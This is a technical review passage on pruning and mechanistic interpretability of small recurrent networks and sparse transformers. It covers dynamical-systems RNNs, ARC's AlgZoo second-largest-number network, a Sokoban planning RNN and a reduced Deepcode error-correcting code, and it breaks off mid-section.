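Hemmer, Brenner and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Recurrent Network Topologies for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied which weights matter in RNNs that learn to imitate a physical or biological system from recordings. Most of their test systems are chaotic, which means that they follow fixed rules but tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. The best known is Lorenz-63, a model of convection in the atmosphere:

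$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The system's state circles one centre for a while, then crosses over and circles another, without ever repeating exactly. Its path traces a shape like a pair of butterfly wings. This shape is the system's attractor, the set of states it stays near in the long run.

| System | Data | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
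| Lorenz-63 | Three simulated variables | Chaotic |
| Rössler | Three simulated variables | Chaotic |
| Lorenz-96 | Five simulated variables | Chaotic |
| Electrocardiogram | About 143 seconds from a human heart | Slightly chaotic |
| Bursting neuron | Three simulated variables | Repeating cycle of fast spikes on a slow wave |

Hemmer and colleagues mainly used a piecewise linear RNN:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} - \bar{h}_{t-1}) + b$$

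Here $\bar{h}_{t-1}$ is the average over the hidden units. The diagonal matrix $A$ determines how much of its own value each unit keeps, and $W$ connects the units. The first few hidden units are also the outputs, one for each observed variable. During training, the researchers reset these units to the recorded values every few steps to keep the network from drifting too far from the data. After training, the network runs freely with no input.

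Prediction error is a poor measure of success here. Even a perfect copy of a chaotic system soon diverges from the original if it starts from a slightly different state. Hemmer and colleagues therefore compared long-run behaviour in two ways. For the geometry, they divided the state space into small boxes (30 per axis for three variables) and computed

$$D_{\text{stsp}} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

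where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the fractions of time that the true system and the network spend in box $i$. With one box per wing, a system that divides its time equally and a network that divides it 90 to 10 would have a $D_{\text{stsp}}$ of 0.51. The measure ignores the order in which the network visits the boxes. Their other measure, $D_H$, covers timing by comparing how strongly the true and generated signals fluctuate at each frequency. Both measures are zero for a perfect match.

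### Pruning by size and by geometry

The pruning procedure had three steps:

1. Train the network from its initial weights, using only the connections that remain.
2. Score every remaining connection in $W$ and remove a fixed percentage with the lowest scores.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their initial values and repeat.

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value. Geometric pruning scores it by the absolute change in $D_{\text{stsp}}$ when the weight is set to zero, so a weight also counts as important if removing it would greatly *improve* the match. Hemmer and colleagues also removed connections at random for comparison.

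Magnitude pruning did little better than random pruning. The difference was not statistically significant in five of ten comparisons, and random pruning was better in one of the other five. Geometric pruning beat random pruning in all ten. For some systems, about 5% of the weights (125 of 2,500 in a 50-unit network) were enough for the best reconstruction. LSTMs and plain RNNs gave similar results.

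Geometric pruning has an advantage on $D_{\text{stsp}}$ because it selects weights by that measure. But it also did better on $D_H$ and on predictions 20 steps ahead, neither of which influenced the selection. The published comparison may understate its advantage, because Hemmer and colleagues discarded training runs that failed numerically, and these were much more common with random and magnitude pruning.

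Geometric pruning takes a lot of computation, however, because scoring each weight requires a new long simulation. It also needs data from the true system, so it measures only how much each weight matters for imitating that system.

A weight's size is a better guide to pruning in some other networks. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, trained RNNs on eight cognitive tasks involving memory, timing or choosing between stimuli. They pruned each network once, without retraining, and measured how much of its original accuracy it retained. The table gives the average advantage of Moore and Chaudhuri's noise-based rule over three other methods, as a fraction of the original accuracy, when between 10% and 80% of the weights had been removed.

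| Compared with | Average advantage of the noise-based rule |
|---|---|
| A costlier rule based on curvature | 0.063 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.174 |
| Random pruning | 0.769 |

Magnitude pruning was about 0.6 better than random pruning on average. But with 80% of the weights removed, magnitude pruning performed at or near chance, while the noise-based rule preserved a substantial part of the accuracy. Much of the rule's success came from strengthening the surviving weights, which also greatly improved magnitude pruning.

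Retraining probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Senthil and Chaudhuri tested which weights a trained network can lose, and deleting weights at random quickly ruins a trained solution. Hemmer and colleagues retrained the network after each round of pruning, so even a random set of connections had a chance to work. But retraining can't be the whole explanation, because Hemmer and colleagues also removed single weights from a trained network and found no clear relation between a weight's size and its effect on the attractor. The kind of task or the way the networks are trained must matter too.

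### The pattern of connections

Hemmer and colleagues also tested whether a pruned network succeeds because of the connections it keeps or their initial weights. Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match its accuracy when trained alone from its original initial weights. Hemmer and colleagues kept the connections that geometric pruning had selected but drew new random initial weights before training. This made little difference, so the pattern of connections mattered far more than the initial weights.

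They then examined the pattern of connections in networks that had lost 92.4% of their weights. These networks had a few hubs (units with many connections), mainly the output units. As in "small-world" networks, any unit could reach any other in a few steps, and units connected to the same unit were often connected to each other.

An algorithm called GeoHub generates such patterns without pruning. It starts with the output units, all connected to one another, and adds the remaining units. New connections are more likely to go to units that already have many, and incoming connections to the output units get extra preference. Hemmer and colleagues trained networks with GeoHub patterns and compared them with networks based on three standard kinds of random graph. GeoHub did best, closely followed by a standard hub pattern. A pure small-world pattern did worse than connections chosen at random.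 GeoHub networks also learned Lorenz-63 in fewer training rounds than the others and performed about as well as fully connected networks.

The hubs at the output units may reflect how the researchers attached the network to the data. Training compares only these units with the data and resets only them to recorded values. This explanation is simpler than the idea that the hubs represent the system the network imitates. Training the same network with separate output weights, so that no hidden unit has a special role, would show whether the hubs remain.

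### Performance, mechanism and readability

A successful pruning experiment can suggest that the smaller network performs as well as the original, works the same way and is easier to understand, but these claims need different evidence.

The results for chaotic systems are good evidence about performance. They show that a network with a small fraction of the usual weights can reproduce the long-run behaviour of several systems. There are limits, which Zhou and colleagues also encountered when they pruned Deepcode.

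These pruning results are weak evidence about mechanism, because Hemmer and colleagues retrained the network after each round and compared each version with the data, not with the full network. For Lorenz-63, a more direct test is to compare the fixed points of the full and pruned networks. Setting the system's three derivatives to zero gives fixed points at (0, 0, 0), (8.49, 8.49, 27) and (−8.49, −8.49, 27), all of them unstable. The last two are the centres of the wings. If both networks have fixed points whose outputs lie near these values, with similar eigenvalues, they probably generate the wings in a similar way. In a piecewise linear network, researchers can calculate the fixed points exactly instead of searching for them.

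Retraining a pruned gated network can restore its performance even when its mechanism has changed greatly. *Investigating Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2024 thesis, reports that LSTMs and GRUs could regain their original performance after losing all their hidden-to-hidden weights. It did not find this for plain RNNs. The difference makes sense because an LSTM's cell state passes from step to step through the forget gate, without using those weights. Each cell can still retain information, but the cells can no longer exchange it through the hidden state. If the original network relied on that exchange, the pruned one must do the task another way.

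Similarly, when Hemmer and colleagues pruned LSTMs by geometry, the procedure eliminated the weights from the hidden state to all three gates and kept those to the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$. This result is easy to interpret because it shows which parts of the architecture are needed to reproduce the system. But a graph with 125 connections is still hard to follow by eye, and knowing that the network has hubs does not explain how it produces the attractor's two wings.

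The number of weights can also be a poor measure of a network's complexity. A piecewise linear network follows a different linear rule for each combination of active and inactive ReLU units. A network with 50 ReLU units has up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about $10^{15}$, and removing weights does not necessarily reduce that number. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) instead limits how many units are nonlinear. A network with two ReLU units and any number of linear ones has at most four regions of state space, each with one linear rule. A researcher can find every candidate fixed point by solving one linear equation per region, then check whether each solution lies in its region.

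Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested the claim about readability on image-classifying vision transformers, which are not recurrent. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class to a fixed standard. In the dense model, the circuits contained 15% of the nodes on average. Pruning 70% or 90% of the weights made the wiring more modular, but the circuits grew by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. They contained fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Retraining without pruning also enlarged the circuits slightly, so a fair test has to compare the pruned model with a dense model that received the same extra training.

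### Training a network to be sparse

One can also force a network to be sparse while it learns, instead of pruning it afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. Unlike RNNs, these transformers don't apply the same weights again at every time step, so the results may not carry over to RNNs.

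After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This method also selects weights by size, but the network can adapt to the pruning throughout training, and a deleted weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

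They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, holding every other node at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The quotation mark circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the string.

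The circuit for closing nested lists allowed a better test, on examples that were not used to find it. The proposed explanation is that the circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should then dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

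Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day to explain each of three circuits, which were chosen because they looked simple, and more complex tasks still involved nodes with several roles.

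A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but showed that the extraction method can find circuits the model does not use. In one nonsense task, the circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun.

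Another test used sentences with two people, in which the correct pronoun refers to the first. In the examples used for extraction, the two people always had opposite genders, so "match the first name" and "use the opposite of the second name" gave the same answers. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Many of the extracted circuits, however, gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero. This is a fault of the extraction, not necessarily of sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights without first looking for a circuit. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

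To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of the dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They describe this result as preliminary, along with a weaker effect from a similar intervention on another task.

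## A 432-parameter network that has resisted full explanation

Even networks built with only a few hundred weights can be hard to explain, although researchers prune networks because fewer weights should be easier to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of RNNs and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has not managed to explain it fully.

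### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 0.3, 1.7 and −0.4, for example, the network should answer "first", because 0.3 is the second-largest number. It reads the numbers one at a time and answers at the end:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t), \qquad y = W_y h_n$$

The hidden state starts at zero, and the network has no biases. The output $y$ contains one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With $d$ hidden units and $n$ numbers, the network has $d^2$ recurrent weights, $d$ input weights and $nd$ output weights.

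| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

These accuracies are for numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. ARC wants to know why the trained networks reach them. Under its standard, an explanation must yield a "mechanistic estimate" of the accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's weights and structure rather than measured from its answers on examples.

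Some mechanistic estimates are poor. For example, without analyzing the ten-number network, one could estimate its accuracy at 10%, the chance of picking the right position at random. ARC therefore uses two measures to judge how good an estimate is.

### Squared error and surprise

The first measure is the squared error of the estimate for a given amount of computation. The baseline is random sampling, which runs the network on $N$ random inputs and uses the fraction of correct answers as the estimate. If the true accuracy is $p$, this estimate has a mean squared error of $p(1-p)/N$.

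For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 samples give an estimate typically within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value. They require about 29 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does almost instantly. The estimate of 10% has a squared error of 0.73, while an estimate from a single sample has an average squared error of 0.045.

An estimate could also be right by luck, or because whoever made it already knew the answer was 95.3%. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy considerably, then averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy versions of the network. This makes the measure partly a causal intervention test, because the method has to predict how changing the weights affects the accuracy.

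The second measure, surprise accounting, counts surprise in bits. A check that had a probability of $1/2^k$ of succeeding by chance adds $k$ bits. Finding that a weight is positive adds one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in $2^{11}$ adds about 11. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the actual accuracy, given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, meaning that the explanation relies on no more coincidences than training had to produce.

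ARC thinks full understanding in this sense is generally harder than matching the squared error of sampling, and now focuses on the latter.

### From 10 parameters to 32

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the trained network led it to a handmade version that is always right:

$$W_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_h = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

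If the inputs are 0.5 and 2, the hidden state is (0.5, 0) after the first number and (1.5, 0) after the second. The scores are 1.5 and −1.5, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, the two units end at ReLU($x_2 - x_1$) and ReLU($x_1 - x_2$), and the scores are $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$.

Rescaling the trained network's hidden units, which does not change its outputs, gives it the same input weights as the handmade network. Its other weights have the same signs as the handmade network's but less tidy values. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedge-shaped regions. In each, the difference between the trained network's two scores is $a_1 x_1 - a_2 x_2$, where the coefficients are positive and depend on the region. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network's answer is right.

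The other two regions contain the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the network has to switch from one answer to the other. It switches in exactly the right place only if $a_1 = a_2$. ARC found that the coefficients were equal to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048, so the network's mistakes lie in two very thin wedges beside the line. Each wedge has an angle of about ½ × 1/2,048 radians. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the two angles together divided by the full circle:

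$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
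| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC judges it plausible that 40 bits matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure the amount of optimisation separately.

The count is also debatable. In each of the four simpler regions, only one hidden unit is active at the end, and the ratio $a_1/a_2$ is the size of one recurrent weight. Knowing whether that weight is larger than 1 settles which coefficient is larger, so the third row is redundant and the total could be 36. Four bits make little difference here, but larger networks involve many more such decisions. ARC acknowledged in a comment on its earlier post about the measure, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), that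 much of this accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

Checking every region separately works for six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. The bits of surprise would soon far exceed the bits needed to store the weights, which are an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. For the 32-parameter network, ARC therefore used approximate symmetries between parts of the network, so that one check could cover several cases. It produced two estimates that use different amounts of computation and could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less certain that it fully understands this network, but the analysis led to a handmade network that gets 99.99% right, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

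### A running maximum in two neurons

The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for hidden units with a recognisable function. It calls them neurons and numbers them from 0. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14, and after rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1. With those rounded weights, their updates are:

$$n_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

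Here $x$ is the number the network is reading, and primes mark new values. The table traces the two neurons over four numbers, starting from zero.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum from before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it, so their sum is always the largest number so far. When 2.0 arrives after a maximum of 0.5, neuron 4 rises to 1.5, and at the next step neuron 2 holds 2.0.

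Neurons 6 and 7 use these values to judge the latest number:

$$n_6' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - x), \qquad n_7' = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x)$$

When 1.2 arrives, neurons 2 and 4 still hold 0.5 and 1.5. Neuron 7 becomes 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, the difference between the maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 becomes 0 because 0.5 is less than 1.2. The zero means 1.2 would be the maximum without the previous number, 2.0, so 1.2 is the second-largest number so far.

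ARC calls this kind of quantity a leave-one-out maximum. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1, which combines the other four neurons, leaves out the one before that. The maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest.

### A better network that isn't an explanation

ARC extended the idea by building a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It finds the second-largest number 99% of the time, so this method works well for the task.

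However, the trained network may do the task differently. It has only 16 neurons, while the handmade network has 22 and would require 726 parameters in the same architecture. ARC has not matched most of the 16 to neurons in the handmade network. The five neurons described above have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are more densely connected.

The two networks also make different mistakes. The trained one is wrong on 4.7% of inputs and the handmade one on about 1%, so on at least 3.7% of inputs only the trained network is wrong. The handmade network can't explain those errors. The running maximum in neurons 2 and 4 can't fall below zero, but the second-largest of ten normally distributed numbers is negative about 1.1% of the time. If all the handmade network's maxima have the same floor, this could account for most of its own errors.

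Rounding the weights also introduces small errors that can build up from step to step, as they can after pruning. If the real neuron 2 kept slightly less than the whole sum each time, the network could treat a smaller number as a new maximum. ARC says that the approximation error becomes more significant for the more complex neurons, but its analysis does not account for this error. An estimate of accuracy would have to include it, because it may determine which answers are wrong.

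### Attempts to finish the explanation

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically, with no more squared error than sampling would give using the same amount of computation. Two readers made progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*.

One reader fitted a formula to the recurrent input of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. The fit was very good (an R² of 0.992, though about 0.95 for some subsets). The formula is also consistent with ARC's analysis, which implies that neuron 6's recurrent input should equal the second-largest number if the largest has just arrived, and the largest otherwise. But the reader had not examined most of the other neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest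 number's position.

The other reader, Martin Keane, reports that the network's hidden state follows a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert its angle into scores for the positions. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, separates sequences in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after. He also found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. The five neurons that are easy to read are therefore not enough to do the task in this network.

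Keane made the network easier to study by setting every input except the two largest to zero, which raised its accuracy from 95.3% to 100%. This suggests that the other eight numbers cause the mistakes, so an explanation that covers only the two largest would predict an accuracy of 100%. The squared error of that prediction is 0.0022, about the same as the error expected from estimating the accuracy by running the network on 20 random inputs.

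ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close and asked whether he could turn his argument into an estimate of the accuracy. To do so, he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active after a large input. This pattern was quite stable. While it stays fixed, the remaining steps combine into a single linear map that ordinary matrix methods can analyse. He posted code and further results, but not the estimate ARC had asked for.

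As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a solution. The software library candle-mi has tools that apply both of ARC's measures to AlgZoo networks, but someone has to supply the estimate they score.

ARC has made progress on a different kind of network, feed-forward networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any input. For example, if the input to a ReLU has a standard normal distribution, its average output can be calculated without sampling as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40. The method similarly follows the distribution of activity through the layers, starting from a normal approximation and adding corrections. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's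 error while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

The method does not solve the AlgZoo challenge. ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, explains that training can make particular higher-order corrections important, and the method would have to be adapted to track them. The method is also most accurate for wide networks, whereas the AlgZoo network has 16 units. An RNN also reuses the same weights at every step, so its steps don't behave like layers with independent random weights.

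### Whether the standard is too strict

The standard is useful because a partial explanation of this network can easily sound complete. Someone who knew about the running maximum and the handmade network might well conclude that the trained network was understood, but having to derive the 95.3% figure shows how much is missing. ARC also points out that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone hoping to understand such a model fully should first be able to understand these networks.

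But sampling is unusually hard to beat when a network is this small and takes so little compute to run, so an explanation can do worse than sampling and still be true. If neurons 2 and 4 hold the running maximum, for instance, raising neuron 2 to 3 partway through a sequence should stop the network from treating a later 2.5 as a new maximum. That prediction can be tested without knowing the overall accuracy.

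Accuracy also doesn't show which inputs a network gets wrong, and a method can estimate it well without producing an explanation that people can read. Wu and colleagues' method gives accurate numbers without identifying what any unit does, and ARC itself describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". The standard is hard to apply when nobody can write down a formula for the inputs, as with movie reviews.

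ARC is unsure whether it will succeed with larger networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, and the director thinks this is less likely than not.

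The standard therefore seems reasonable for a claim that a network is *fully* understood, but too strict for a claim about part of one. The five tests of faithfulness are more useful for partial claims, since they can support a statement about two neurons even if the other 14 remain unexplained.

### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) partially explains a much larger RNN that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. Planning ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how boxes move.

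In this convolutional network, the hidden state consists of grids called channels, and small sets of weights called kernels apply the same rule at every location. Taufeeque and colleagues found that some channels store the network's plan. Each of these "path channels" stands for one direction, and high activity at a location means that the network will push a box there in that direction.

They then found that the kernels connecting the path channels encode how each action changes a position, so a kernel can extend a planned path by another step. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals.

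Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the goal is on square 6. The box needs five pushes to the right, from squares 1 to 5. If each update adds one push at each end, the plan grows like this:

| Update | Pushes planned from the box | Pushes planned from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 |

The two halves meet after three updates, whereas a plan growing only from the box would need five. If an obstacle blocks the path, the channels have negative values there. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and cancel its last few steps, so an alternative can emerge. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

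The activity in the path channels corresponds to future moves, and the weights between those channels are suited to building a plan of those moves. Together, these findings support the account better than the activity alone would. The account also predicts that adding a negative value to the middle of a planned path will make the network reroute the box, and that strengthening a different direction at a box's location will change the next push.

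ARC's standard would require deducing from the network's weights an estimate of how many levels it solves. Knowing how the network extends and revises a path is not enough to make that estimate, because the result also depends on how often the network settles on a bad plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse engineering as partial, and say that the kernels represent only part of a model of how actions change the game. They can still explain in familiar terms how a large network plans, while ARC can't yet explain how a network with 16 hidden units gets 95.3% of its answers right.

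## Deepcode, a learned error-correcting code reduced to a few formulas

ARC's handmade network was more accurate than the 432-parameter RNN it was supposed to explain, so it could not account for the RNN's mistakes. Research on Deepcode ran into a similar difficulty. Deepcode is an error-correcting code that two recurrent networks learned together, one to send a message over a noisy channel and the other to recover it. The two networks have over 65,000 parameters, and Zhou and colleagues wrote formulas that do the same job with 43. The formulas are simple enough to work through by hand, and on a clean channel they make fewer errors than Deepcode, but it is harder to say how well they describe Deepcode.

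### A noisy channel with feedback

The transmitter sends a number $x$, and the receiver gets $y = x + n$, where $n$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The signal's power, the average of $x^2$, may not exceed 1. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then $-10\log_{10}\sigma^2$ decibels, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at 0 dB and about 0.79 at 2 dB.

The simplest code sends a 0 as −1 and a 1 as +1, and the receiver looks only at the sign. At 0 dB, the noise flips the sign 16% of the time. Sending every bit three times and averaging lowers the bit error rate (BER) to about 4%. Deepcode also uses three symbols per bit, but even its small versions get fewer than one bit in 10,000 wrong at 0 dB.

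It can do this because the channel has feedback. After each symbol, the receiver sends back the value it received. If the return link is noiseless, the transmitter can subtract what it sent from that value to find the exact noise. Feedback can make short messages much more reliable, although Shannon proved in 1956 that it doesn't raise the capacity of such a channel.

The classic way to use feedback is the Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme of 1966. The transmitter sends the whole message as one number, then uses every later transmission to correct the receiver's estimate of it. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Deepcode*, point out that the scheme requires extremely precise arithmetic, because a 50-bit message has to be one of $2^{50}$ closely spaced values, and that it breaks down if the feedback contains any noise.

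### Deepcode's two phases

Kim and colleagues first trained two recurrent networks together without any further structure, but the networks gained nothing from the feedback. They next borrowed an idea used for channels that lose some symbols, where the transmitter can send everything once and then repeat whatever was lost.

In Deepcode's first phase, the transmitter sends 50 message bits plainly, as −1 or +1. In the second phase, an RNN with 50 tanh units goes through the bits in order and produces two parity symbols for each, which makes 150 symbols in total. At step $i$, the RNN receives four numbers:

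- the message bit $b_i$
- the noise $n_i$ on that bit's plain symbol in the first phase
- the noises $n_{i-1,1}$ and $n_{i-1,2}$ on the two parity symbols from the previous step

The parity symbols $c_{i,1}$ and $c_{i,2}$ are weighted sums of the hidden units. The decoder is a two-layer bidirectional GRU. It starts only after receiving all the symbols, so it can use later parity symbols to correct earlier bits.

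Kim and colleagues trained both networks together on simulated noise, solely to reduce the decoder's errors on the message bits. The last bits were the least reliable at first because few parity symbols come after them. They therefore added an extra 0 to the end of each message and used training to set the power for each position.

At 2 dB with noiseless feedback, Deepcode's BER was about a thousandth of that of the Schalkwijk-Kailath scheme, whose errors came mostly from rounding. It was about a hundredth of the BER of a no-feedback turbo code from the LTE phone standard.

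Kim and colleagues also looked for an explanation by plotting the parity symbols against the first-phase noise. The parity symbols stayed near zero when the noise had pushed the plain symbol further towards the correct side, and grew in proportion to the noise when it had pushed the symbol the wrong way. They still concluded that how Deepcode exploits the feedback "remains mysterious".

### Five hidden units in place of 50

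Zhou and colleagues began by looking for a smaller network. They tried an empirical balanced realization, which projects the network's dynamics onto fewer directions while trying to preserve the relation between inputs and outputs. The reduced model kept nearly all the "energy" that the method measures, but its BER was poor. They then tried teacher-student training, in which a small network learns from the large one. This worked better, but not as well as training a small network on the original task from scratch.

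Only about 13 of the 50 weights leading from the hidden units to the parity symbols were large, so the researchers retrained Deepcode with 13 units or fewer. Networks with five and seven units performed well. Larger networks did better on noisy channels and smaller ones on clean channels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a large network is hard to train when it makes very few errors. Kim and colleagues trained on four million examples, or 200 million bits if each example was a full message. At a BER of $10^{-8}$, a network would get only about two of those bits wrong.

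Zhou and colleagues then pruned the small encoders, starting with the smallest weights. The table shows how much they could remove at 0 dB before the BER rose sharply.

| Hidden units | Input weights removed | Recurrent weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% (10 of 20) | 60% (15 of 25) |
| 7 | 50% (14 of 28) | 40% (about 20 of 49) |

Pruning by size is less risky here than in many other networks because the encoder's inputs and hidden units vary on a similar scale at 0 dB. The researchers also retrained the decoder after pruning the encoder.

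With the surviving weights, three units of the five-unit encoder depend only on the current bit and its first-phase noise. The other two depend only on the previous parity noises and the previous hidden state. This pattern accounts exactly for the limits in the table. The three units without recurrent inputs lack five recurrent weights each, 15 in total, and all five units use only two of the four inputs, so ten input weights are missing.

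### How long an input matters

To find out how far back the encoder's memory reaches, Zhou and colleagues changed one input at step $t$ and measured the average change in the parity symbols at every step from then on:

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\big(|c_{i,1} - c'_{i,1}| + |c_{i,2} - c'_{i,2}|\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=t}^{K} \mathbb{I}\big(L_i > \delta \max_{k \ge t} L_k\big)$$

The primes mark the parity symbols after the change, $K$ is the number of message bits, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The influence length $\mathcal{L}$ is the number of steps at which the effect exceeds a fraction $\delta$ of its peak. Zhou and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05 and $t$ to 5. For example, if the effects at successive steps were 1, 0.4, 0.03 and 0, the influence length would be 2.

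The table compares the networks at 0 dB, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If a cell has two numbers, they refer to the first and second parity symbols.

| Network | Bit flipped | First-phase noise, ±1 | Parity noise, ±1 | First-phase noise, ±3 | Parity noise, ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Deepcode, 50 units | 4 | 4 | 3, 3 | 5 | 4, 4 |
| Retrained, 50 units | 3 | 3 | 3, 3 | 4 | 3, 3 |
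| Retrained, 7 units | 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| Retrained, 5 units | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2, 2 |
| Formulas | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 |

Kim and colleagues had earlier found that Deepcode had the same BER on 500-bit messages as on 50-bit ones, which is consistent with short memories. By contrast, a turbo code, which links distant bits, becomes more reliable as messages get longer.

With perturbations of 100 or more, the seven-unit network's influence lengths reached 5 to 6, nearly the same as the original's. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that seven units may be enough. But noise of 100 standard deviations never occurs, so the smaller perturbations are more informative. At those, all the retrained networks, even the one with 50 units, had shorter influence lengths than the original. The five-unit network's were two or three times shorter at ±1.

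### Two units that hardly ever change

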